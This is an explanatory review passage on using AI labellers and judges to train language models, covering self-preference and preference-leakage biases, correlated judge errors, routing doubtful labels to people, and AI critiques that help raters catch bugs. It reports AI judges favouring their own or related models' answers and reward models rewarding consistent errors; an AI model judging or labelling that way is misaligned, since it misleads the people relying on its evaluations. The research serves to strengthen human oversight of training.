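| Bai and colleagues | 16 principles, worked examples, 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harm, and all the helpfulness labels | More than 18,000 comparisons of finished models |
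| Lee and colleagues | Rating instructions, and 3,000–4,000 human labels per task for choosing the prompt | Three ratings for each of about 2,000 sets of answers |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Guidelines for rubrics, weights, and some of the reference answers | Physicians' rubrics |

Leading laboratories appear to work in a similar way, though they publish few details. Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. People wrote it, with feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers, that can help train later versions of Claude. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons for them, which Anthropic hopes will help its models in situations that no rule covers.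 Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the proportions of human and AI labels. OpenAI has also used feedback from ordinary users, including in a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

These contributions give people considerable control over what an AI labeller looks for, but much less over whether it applies the standard correctly. People can find out whether it does only by checking its labels.

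### Position, length and self-preference

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the answers and counting how often the labeller chose the same position both times. This happened 18% of the time with their largest model and 56% with their smallest. In these cases, the largest nearly always favoured the first answer, while the smallest favoured the second. A prompt can also include an instruction to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, as one reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025) does, but swapping shows how large the position bias is.

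Length has no such simple fix. The policy that Lee and colleagues trained on AI labels wrote summaries 24% longer than the starting policy's, and the one trained on human labels wrote summaries 22% longer. On this task, switching to AI labels neither caused the growth nor prevented it.

Self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own answers, is harder to measure because a model's own answers may be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could check whether an answer met each criterion. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own answers on a criterion by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no bias. On coding problems the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for two of the Gemma models. GPT-5's judgements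 were right 97% of the time, but its errors fell disproportionately on its own programs. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most reported self-preference arises because a model that answers a question wrongly is also likely to judge answers to that question badly, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the earlier results lost statistical significance. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias they measured remains after controlling for difficulty, so the size of the true effect is disputed.

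The dispute matters less for a developer who wants to train a policy, because under either explanation, a labeller that is the same model as the policy will accept too many of the policy's wrong answers. But the remedy depends on the explanation. An unrelated labeller should reduce true self-preference, while difficult questions need a more capable labeller or a reference answer.

The format of the label also affects self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found was much stronger in comparisons than in rubrics or ratings. Criteria that describe a fault were more vulnerable to it than criteria that describe a merit. This is a reason to write "avoids putting Collins on the surface", which is how Gunjal and colleagues worded their pitfalls. A vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

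### Preference leakage

An AI labeller can also favour a model that was trained on its answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines this bias as a judge scoring a model higher because the model's training data came from the judge or a related model. Two models are related if one was built or trained from the other, or if they belong to the same family.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained copies of a small model ("students") on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score for the pair is the average of this excess and the equivalent excess for Gemini judging its own student.

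The leakage scores on two benchmarks ranged from about zero to 37%. They were large for both pairs that included Gemini and close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama pair, so leakage depends heavily on the models involved. Leakage also increased with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge.

Li and colleagues studied evaluation, but the same thing could happen when a related judge labels data for a reward model. Many policies start by imitating a stronger model's answers. If another model from that stronger model's family then labels the data, the reward model may learn to reward that family's style. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging, but warns that different families may have similar training data.

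That warning has some support. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

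### Mistakes that more labels cannot remove

If an AI labeller has the same confusion about Collins and Aldrin as the policy, it may choose answer A whichever order the answers come in and whichever principle it is given. Having it label a thousand more answers about the Moon then trains the reward model on that many more examples of the mistake, and the reward model gives the policy's false statements high scores.

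Adding other AI judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel's effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

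The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the 71.8% its best member achieved alone. Its predicted accuracy was 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to 94%.

More capable judges make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of their errors are shared. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges each err on 8% of items, they both err on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that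 rate, they both err on about 5%, so most of one judge's mistakes are also the other's. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

Adding weaker judges to a panel made its errors more independent but raised its accuracy only slightly. Six frontier models had an effective number of independent judges of 1.88 and a majority-vote accuracy of 90.0%. Adding five small open-weight models raised these figures to 3.83 and 91.5%, but accuracy was still below the three-model panel's 93.3%.

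In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate the judges on a panel are and which errors they share. These labels have to come from outside the panel: from people, a program or an answer key. They can also help a developer decide which items to send to people, or test whether a policy is exploiting the reward model.

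### The faults of human labels

People are an imperfect source of trusted labels. In Kohli's datasets, 100 people labelled each sentence pair, and on some pairs they split almost evenly among the three possible labels. A single human label on such a pair is close to random, and there may be no correct answer for an AI labeller to match.

Human errors can be systematic too. The raters in Lee and colleagues' study favoured longer summaries, so the win rates against the starting policy fell by 12 points after adjusting for length. Bai and colleagues' earlier raters taught an assistant to be evasive. In both cases, collecting more labels under the same instructions would have reinforced the problem.

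A rater's attention also varies. Someone who looks up the crew for the first Moon answer may not do so for the hundredth, and a wrong name is hard to notice in a fluent answer with exact dates. As policies improve, their remaining errors tend to be plausible ones that a tired or hurried rater accepts. For example, Lee and colleagues found that their policy trained on human feedback gave a writer's age as 20 in a summary, though the original post didn't mention it. They saw several cases where this policy invented details and the one trained on AI feedback didn't, but a small blind test found no significant difference in accuracy.

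*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that AI judges trained on human ratings inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those ratings.

Human errors seem to be less alike than AI errors. By Kohli's measure, human raters had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel. However, the comparison favours people because the majority human view defined the right answer, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct.

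### Whether AI labels are good enough

Results like those of Lee and colleagues support using AI labels on most items. Raters liked the policy trained on AI labels as much as the one trained on human labels for summaries and helpful answers, and judged its answers harmless more often. Each AI label cost about a tenth as much as a human one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue. AI judges do especially well when they have the correct answer to compare with. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), such a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98–100% of answers to factual questions. Human labels are also noisy enough that replacing one with an AI label often loses little.

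Critics of AI labelling can accept that the labels are accurate on average and still object that the policy is likely to share the remaining errors. The studies of correlated errors support this objection, although most of them test judges on benchmarks and don't check whether the errors carry over to a trained policy. Accuracy also varies by subject. The three frontier models that scored 91–93% on RewardBench agreed with the reference labels on only 71% of 300 pairs about safety, and a majority vote lowered this to 68%. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that AI grades for answers to a Polish legal examination differed substantially from human grades. Lee and colleagues themselves say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

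The evidence supports using AI labels by default when a reference answer is available, or when the goal is to match people's preferences and a recent sample of human labels agrees with the AI labels. It doesn't support dropping human checks, because agreement among AI judges reveals little about the errors they share. Even a modest human sample can reveal these errors if the raters have the time and expertise to find them and don't see the AI labels first.

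## Deciding which items people should judge

Few developers can afford to have people check every AI label. If people check a random tenth of the labels, they spend most of their time confirming ones that were already right. Routing instead sends people the items they are most likely to judge better than the AI labeller does.

### When routing pays

Let s be the share of items that go to people, h the people's accuracy on those items, and a the AI labeller's accuracy on the same items. The AI labeller still judges everything else, so accuracy there stays the same. Routing therefore changes overall accuracy by

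gain = s × (h − a)

The formula doesn't include anyone's overall accuracy, so people who are worse than the AI labeller on the whole dataset can still improve the labels. In this invented example, the developer has 10,000 pairs of answers and sends people the 1,500 on which the AI labeller is least confident:

| | Pairs | AI labeller's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, sent to people | 1,500 | 60% | 76% |
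| Higher confidence, left to the AI labeller | 8,500 | 95.3% | 80.7% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 90% | 80% |

Accuracy rises by 0.15 × 16 = 2.4 percentage points, from 90% to 92.4%. If the developer instead sent the same people 1,500 random pairs and used their labels, accuracy would fall by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. On a real fact-checking task, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by sending people 280 of 1,918 items, although people were less accurate than the AI system overall.

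Each pair routed to a person adds h − a correct labels on average, so each extra correct label costs the price of a human label divided by h − a. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, this is about $4.20 when the gap h − a is 16 percentage points and $33.50 when it is 2 points. At $33.50, the developer might do better to buy more detailed labels.

Routing items to people requires a confidence score that shows where the AI labeller is likely to be wrong. To find the 1,500 most doubtful pairs, the score only has to rank pairs by how doubtful they are. To decide whether the next 500 are also worth sending, the developer needs to know how accurate the labeller is on them, which requires the score to be well calibrated. For example, the labeller should be right on 60% of the pairs to which it gives 60% confidence.

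For routing to help, people must also make different errors from the AI labeller. In the example, the AI labeller is wrong on 600 of the 1,500 routed pairs. People correct 450 of these but replace 210 correct labels with wrong ones, a net gain of 240. If the same pairs confused both, and people corrected only 210 of the 600 while still introducing 210 errors, there would be no gain. For instance, an AI labeller might be unsure whether Collins or Aldrin walked on the Moon, but a rater relying on memory may do no better.

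### Finding the likely mistakes

A labeller's own confidence is one guide to its mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use another: whether a reward model trained on the AI labels agrees with each of them. The reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels follow, so a label that breaks these patterns stands out. RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works in rounds:

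1. An AI labeller, GPT-4o, chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, the reward model computes Δ, the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other. The developer ranks the pairs from the highest Δ to the lowest.
4. The developer finds two sharp bends in the curve of ranked values. Most labels above the upper bend (the "elbow") are right, and many below the lower bend (the "knee") are wrong.
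5. In the first round, people check a few labels above the elbow, less than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree, the developer rewrites the AI labeller's instructions.
6. The developer reverses the labels with the most negative Δ and sends people the pairs that come next.
7. The new training set contains each human label four times, together with the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. It leaves out the doubtful AI labels.
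8. The developer trains a new reward model on this set and returns to step 3.

If the elbow is at Δ = 3 and the knee at Δ = 0.5, the pairs divide like this:

| Δ | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | The AI label stays |
| 0.5 to 3 | The AI label stays if Δ is far enough above the knee, and otherwise drops out of this round's training |
| −3 to 0.5 | People judge the pairs, starting from −3, until the round's budget runs out |
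| Below −3 | The label is reversed without a human check |

The cut-off for reversing a label is the negative of the elbow value. If a lead of three points is enough to trust a label, a deficit of three is enough to reverse it. Suppose GPT-4o mistakenly labels answer A better in the Moon example. If its other labels usually favour accurate answers, the reward model might score B two points higher. Δ is then −2, which falls between the two cut-offs, so the pair goes to a person.

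Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on two public datasets, HH-RLHF and TL;DR. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training comparisons of assistant answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons of summaries. The rounds used a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset. The table shows how often the reward models chose the preferred answer in new pairs.

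| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels for 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) of the dataset | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| The whole dataset, relabelled by the RLTHF reward model | 91.8% | 89.6% |

The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets, and they amount to 24% and 28% of the pairs in the quarter that RLTHF used. Even so, each human label on a pair selected by RLTHF raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for HH-RLHF, and about five times as much for TL;DR.

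A separate test, which used the weaker GPT-4o mini as the AI labeller, shows which parts of the method matter:

| Version, after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the reward model barely improved, so repeated ranking and retraining could not correct the AI labeller's errors. Human labels also helped little when the developer simply mixed them with the AI labels, probably because the many remaining AI errors outweighed them. Collecting the human labels over several rounds scored up to 4.2 points higher than collecting them all at once. Xu and colleagues recommend just two batches, because they saw no clear benefit from smaller ones.

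They also trained policies directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's on about 4,000 prompts:

| Labels from GPT-4o and people | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
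| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, AI labels alone did not improve the policy. RLTHF beat having humans label every pair by about two points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy labels. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so this lead is less certain than the lead over AI labels.

### What stood in for the people

The "human" labels in these experiments came from the existing datasets, not from new annotation, and Xu and colleagues changed many of them first, according to the paper's appendix. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the resulting labels as correct. They said they did this because the original labels contain many errors, which tend to fall among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Policies trained on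 the changed labels did perform better, with a win rate of 55.7% on HH-RLHF compared with 51.0% for the original labels.

This limits the results in two ways. First, the accuracy figures measure agreement with a standard that a reward model helped to define, and that standard is probably easier for another reward model to learn than people's actual choices. People agree with one another on only about 73–77% of the summary comparisons, so a model that scores 88% on TL;DR can't be predicting individual raters' choices that accurately.

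Second, the simulated raters were never wrong by this standard, even on the hardest pairs, so h in the routing formula was 100%. If the AI labeller is right on 40% of the routed pairs, perfect raters raise accuracy on them by 60 points, but raters who are right 75% of the time raise it by only 35. RLTHF would also repeat each mistake the raters made four times in the training data. The experiments therefore support RLTHF's method of finding doubtful labels, but they don't establish that 6% is enough with real raters.

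GPT-4o is also an old model. A current model would probably make fewer labelling errors at the start, leaving people less to correct. But the choice of model may matter less for the final accuracy, because with human labels on 10% of the data, RLTHF reached almost the same accuracy with GPT-4o mini as with GPT-4o.

### How many items to send

RLTHF lets the developer decide how many labels people review. One natural choice is to match the AI labeller's error rate. If 10% of its labels are wrong, people could correct them all by reviewing only those labels. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on six classification tasks. In its method, ACT, one AI system labels every item, an AI critic estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review the labels the critic rates most likely to be wrong.

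The critic missed many errors. GPT-4o mislabelled 283 of 940 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. It then acted as its own critic, and people reviewed the 283 labels it rated most suspicious. Only 160 of those were wrong, though a random selection of the same size would have caught about 85 errors. The reviews raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.9% but left 123 errors. The best critic, Qwen2.5-VL, caught 170 errors.

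Because of these missed errors, models trained on the reviewed labels did slightly worse than models trained on human labels alone. Adding a buffer of 10% to the human budget nearly closed the gap on four of the six datasets and narrowed it on the other two. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the AI labeller's accuracy on a small set of human labels, then setting the human budget at its error rate plus a buffer. Increasing the buffer further helps less and less, because on most of the datasets people would have had to review nearly every item to remove the last errors. All six tasks had a fixed list of possible labels, so comparisons of long answers may need a different buffer.

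A buffer gives no assurance about how many errors remain. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, start from the error rate that the developer will accept and work out how much can safely go to cheaper labellers. Each item gets an uncertainty score, and two thresholds divide the items among a fast model, a slower model that reasons first, and people. HyPAC chooses the thresholds so that

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

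With ε and α both set to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen thresholds keep the error rate at or below 5%. To set them, the developer needs a calibration set, a random sample of the data with human labels:

1. For each pair of thresholds, count how many items in the calibration set would end up with a wrong label. Items that would go to people count as correct.
2. Add a safety margin to the observed error rate R, which gives the upper bound R + 1.645 × σ/√m. Here m is the number of items and σ is the standard deviation of the errors.
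3. Among the threshold pairs whose upper bound is no more than 5%, choose the cheapest.

The margin depends on the size of the calibration set, as these invented results show:

| Calibration items | Wrong labels | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 3% | 4.4% | Yes |
| 400 | 16 | 4% | 5.6% | No |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 5.8% | No |

Zeng and colleagues used calibration sets of 100 to 500 items. HyPAC cut the labelling cost by 78.5% on a set of mathematics problems, with an average error rate of 4.0%, and by 49.4% on general knowledge questions, with an error rate of 4.1%. A similar method without the safety margin exceeded the 5% limit. The margin in step 2 relies on an approximation that holds for large samples, and they found that the error rate still occasionally exceeded the limit. Stricter formulas avoid this but reduce the cost by less.

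The savings are less certain than the error rates. Zeng and colleagues assumed that a human label costs as much as 32,768 tokens of model output, and left out the cost of labelling the calibration set. The mathematics test used 300 of its 500 problems for calibration, leaving only 200 on which to save money. But a few hundred calibration labels would be a minor cost for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

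HyPAC's guarantee treats human labels as correct, so it limits disagreement with people, even on items where people are wrong. It also limits only the average error rate. If one subject makes up a tenth of the data and 40% of its labels are wrong, while 1% of the remaining labels are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.9% and the thresholds pass. Finally, the guarantee holds only for data like the calibration set. A policy's answers change during training, so a developer who keeps labelling them needs new calibration items from time to time.

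### Deferring to a stronger AI judge

The more accurate judge in the routing formula can also be an AI system. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, the policy generates four answers to each prompt during training, and a small reward model based on Llama 3.1 compares them in pairs. When the reward model is uncertain about a pair, a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, judges it instead.

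The method distinguishes between two reasons for uncertainty. A pair may be so close that people would also disagree about it, in which case a stronger judge adds little. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case a stronger judge may well be more accurate. The method therefore measures how far each pair is from the training data and sends it to the stronger judge only when this distance exceeds a threshold. RLTHF's ranking does not separate the two reasons, because Δ can be small for either.

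On RM-Bench, the benchmark where style often favours the wrong answer, deferring on unfamiliar pairs worked better than deferring on random ones:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most unfamiliar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The routing formula shows that the advantage comes from sending the judge the pairs on which it most outperforms the reward model. Sending 44.1% of the pairs gained 13.9 points, so the judge must have been about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on those pairs. It would have been only about 11 points more accurate on the other pairs. These estimates are approximate because the benchmark's scores are averages over subjects.

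The judge also took longer on unfamiliar pairs, so counting calls overstates the benefit of choosing them. It is fairer to compare the methods at equal time. With 540 seconds of judging on RewardBench, accuracy was 90.6% when the judge received the 24% of pairs chosen by unfamiliarity, and 89.1% when it received 42% chosen at random.

The trained policies improved less. When the judge decided about 18% of the pairs, the policy's win rate on a test of difficult user questions was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random deferral and 28.1% for the reward model alone. The method also treats the judge's choice as almost certain, so a wrong verdict strongly affects training. The paper suggests that the most uncertain pairs could instead go to people, whose labels could then improve the reward model.

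### Confident errors that nobody sees

Routing's main weakness is that it can't catch errors the AI labeller makes confidently. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the AI labeller is wrong on 400 of the 8,500 pairs it keeps. People judge only the other 1,500, so they never see these errors, and their labels can't be used to estimate how many there are.

Confident errors are common. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 usually reported 90–100% confidence but were right much less often. For GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 to 47 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Newer models still make confident errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), models answered legal questions and rated their own confidence out of 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, was wrong with a confidence of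 9 or more in 6.7% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. A developer who sent people only the answers with confidence below 9 would miss all of these errors.

A developer can correct a model's overconfidence by comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy on labelled items and adjusting the scores to match. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier research on AI judges had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. It is safer to fit the correction on a sample of the data the developer wants to label.

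RLTHF doesn't depend on stated confidence, but it can miss consistent errors in the same way. If GPT-4o regularly prefers answers that sound authoritative, the reward model trained on its labels will learn to prefer them too. The reward model then agrees with those labels, so Δ is high and the wrong labels go straight into the next training set. The check in step 5 is too small to rule this out. It covers 0.1% of the pairs, or about 40 for a quarter of HH-RLHF, and an error that affects 2% of the pairs has a 45% chance of not appearing among them.

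The remedy is to send people a random sample of items regardless of confidence. If people judge 600 of the 8,500 pairs that the AI labeller kept, they should find about 28 errors. This corrects few of the 400, but the developer can use it to estimate the error rate among confident labels at about 5%, give or take 2 points. The sample is also likely to include each common type of error. A mistake that affects one pair in 200 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 600 random pairs, and a 63% chance among 200.

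HyPAC has this protection built in, because its calibration set is a random sample and includes confident errors in their normal proportion. If the AI labeller is overconfident, fewer thresholds pass the test and more items go to people. A poor confidence score therefore raises the cost but doesn't break the guarantee.

Using a random sample to correct the training as well can make the model much less accurate. ACT includes a training loss that weights each reviewed item by one divided by its chance of review, so that it also represents similar items that nobody reviewed. This removes bias only if every item has some chance of review, and very small chances produce very large weights. When Lin and colleagues set the chance of review in proportion to the estimated chance of error, a model for recognising cars reached only 11.5% accuracy, compared with 86.0% when people reviewed the most suspicious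 labels.

A random sample is more useful for finding what the AI labeller gets wrong. If several of the 28 errors involve astronauts' names, the developer can search the dataset for similar questions and send all of them to people, regardless of the AI labeller's confidence.

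## Giving human raters AI help

The items that routing sends to people are often hard for people too. Rater assistance can make these items easier to judge by showing raters an AI system's evidence, critique or verdict before they decide. The main danger is over-reliance, because a rater who trusts a wrong verdict may do worse than one who had no help.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed using AI to help human raters. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simple form of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to summarise passages and to critique summaries. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

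Assisted raters found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and gave them a lower average rating (4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6). The largest increase was in minor flaws.

Some of the extra flaws could have been false alarms that raters accepted too readily. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote the summaries also judged the raters' other criticisms and found about the same share valid with help (71%) as without it (73%). Assisted raters therefore found more real flaws with about the same accuracy, but still missed more than half of the planted ones.

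These raters listed flaws in one summary at a time, whereas most reward models train on comparisons. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help people compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

A model can also have information about a flaw that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues measured this by generating two answers to a question and choosing between them in two ways:

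- The model estimated the probability that each answer had a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability won.
- The model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

For summaries, the first method chose better answers, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. In the Moon example, the model might give answer A a high probability of error but write only that the answer should mention the landing site. For addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, critiques were the better guide. The model's estimates for summaries may also have been based on the writing style of less careful writers, not on any particular flaw. Either way, a developer can ask for a closer check when the model gives a high probability of a flaw but writes only a trivial critique.

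### Bugs caught and bugs invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so they knew what a good critique should find when they later rated critiques of that code.

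CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did.

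| Reviewer | Real bugs caught | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | Between the other two |

People in the teams started from CriticGPT's critique and often deleted some of its comments, but less often added their own. They seem to have mainly filtered the critic's claims, so they would probably also miss a bug that CriticGPT missed.

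A developer can adjust the balance between caught and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of problems listed

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and lists two problems, while another scores 1.4 and lists five. If each listed problem adds λ = 0.1 to the score, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 2.2 to 1.9, but raising λ to 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, at 2.9 to 2.6. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting produces the best training data, because finding out would require collecting labels and training a policy at each one. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that consistently affect the labels.

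Critiques can also help find old labels that should be rechecked. CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

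### Combining routing with help

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing and rater assistance on the same data. Their fact-checking task used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Each had a gold label, "accurate" or "inaccurate", from the majority of three trained fact-checkers. The AI system, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked each sentence in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
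2. It searched the web for each claim.
3. It selected relevant quotations, word for word, from the search results.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The system did this 50 times per sentence. On average, 33 of the runs passed a format check, and the system took the most common verdict among them as its final verdict. Its confidence was the share of those runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called the second Moon sentence inaccurate, the confidence would be 61%.

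The human raters came from an online platform and had no special training in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). Under routing, they rated the 280 sentences on which the system's confidence was 62% or less.

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Correct labels out of 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
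|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60.5% | 169 | 87.7% |
| People without help, by majority | 71.3% | 200 | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotations, by majority | 84.5% | 237 | 91.3% |

The last column follows from the routing formula. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, so unassisted people add 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points to the system's 87.7%. Assisted people add 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) = 3.5 points, which gives 91.2% and matches the reported figure to within rounding. Help made people 13 points more accurate on the hard sentences but raised overall accuracy by only two points, because people handled only those 280 sentences.

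These gains may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the results.

### Which parts of the AI system's work to show

The system's five steps produce several things that a rater could see. For the second sentence of answer A, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | A list of web pages about Apollo 11, with short extracts |
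| Evidence | A quotation stating that Collins stayed in orbit |
| Reasoning | "Source 1 contradicts the claim that Collins walked on the surface." |
| Verdict | "Inaccurate" |
| Confidence | "Low (61%)" |

Jain and colleagues compared nine displays of AI help against no help, using separate groups of about 72 people. They counted a display as causing over-reliance if raters who saw it were less accurate than unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI system got wrong. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

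| Display | All 280 | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the system's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. The fuller display helped most when the AI system was right and did the most harm when the system was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Evidence alone helped less when the system was right but did no harm when it was wrong. It was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

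Raters could use the evidence without accepting the system's conclusion. If the system finds a page stating that Collins stayed in orbit but misreads it and calls the sentence accurate, the rater can still see from the quotation that the sentence is false. A written explanation based on the misreading can lead the rater to make the same mistake.

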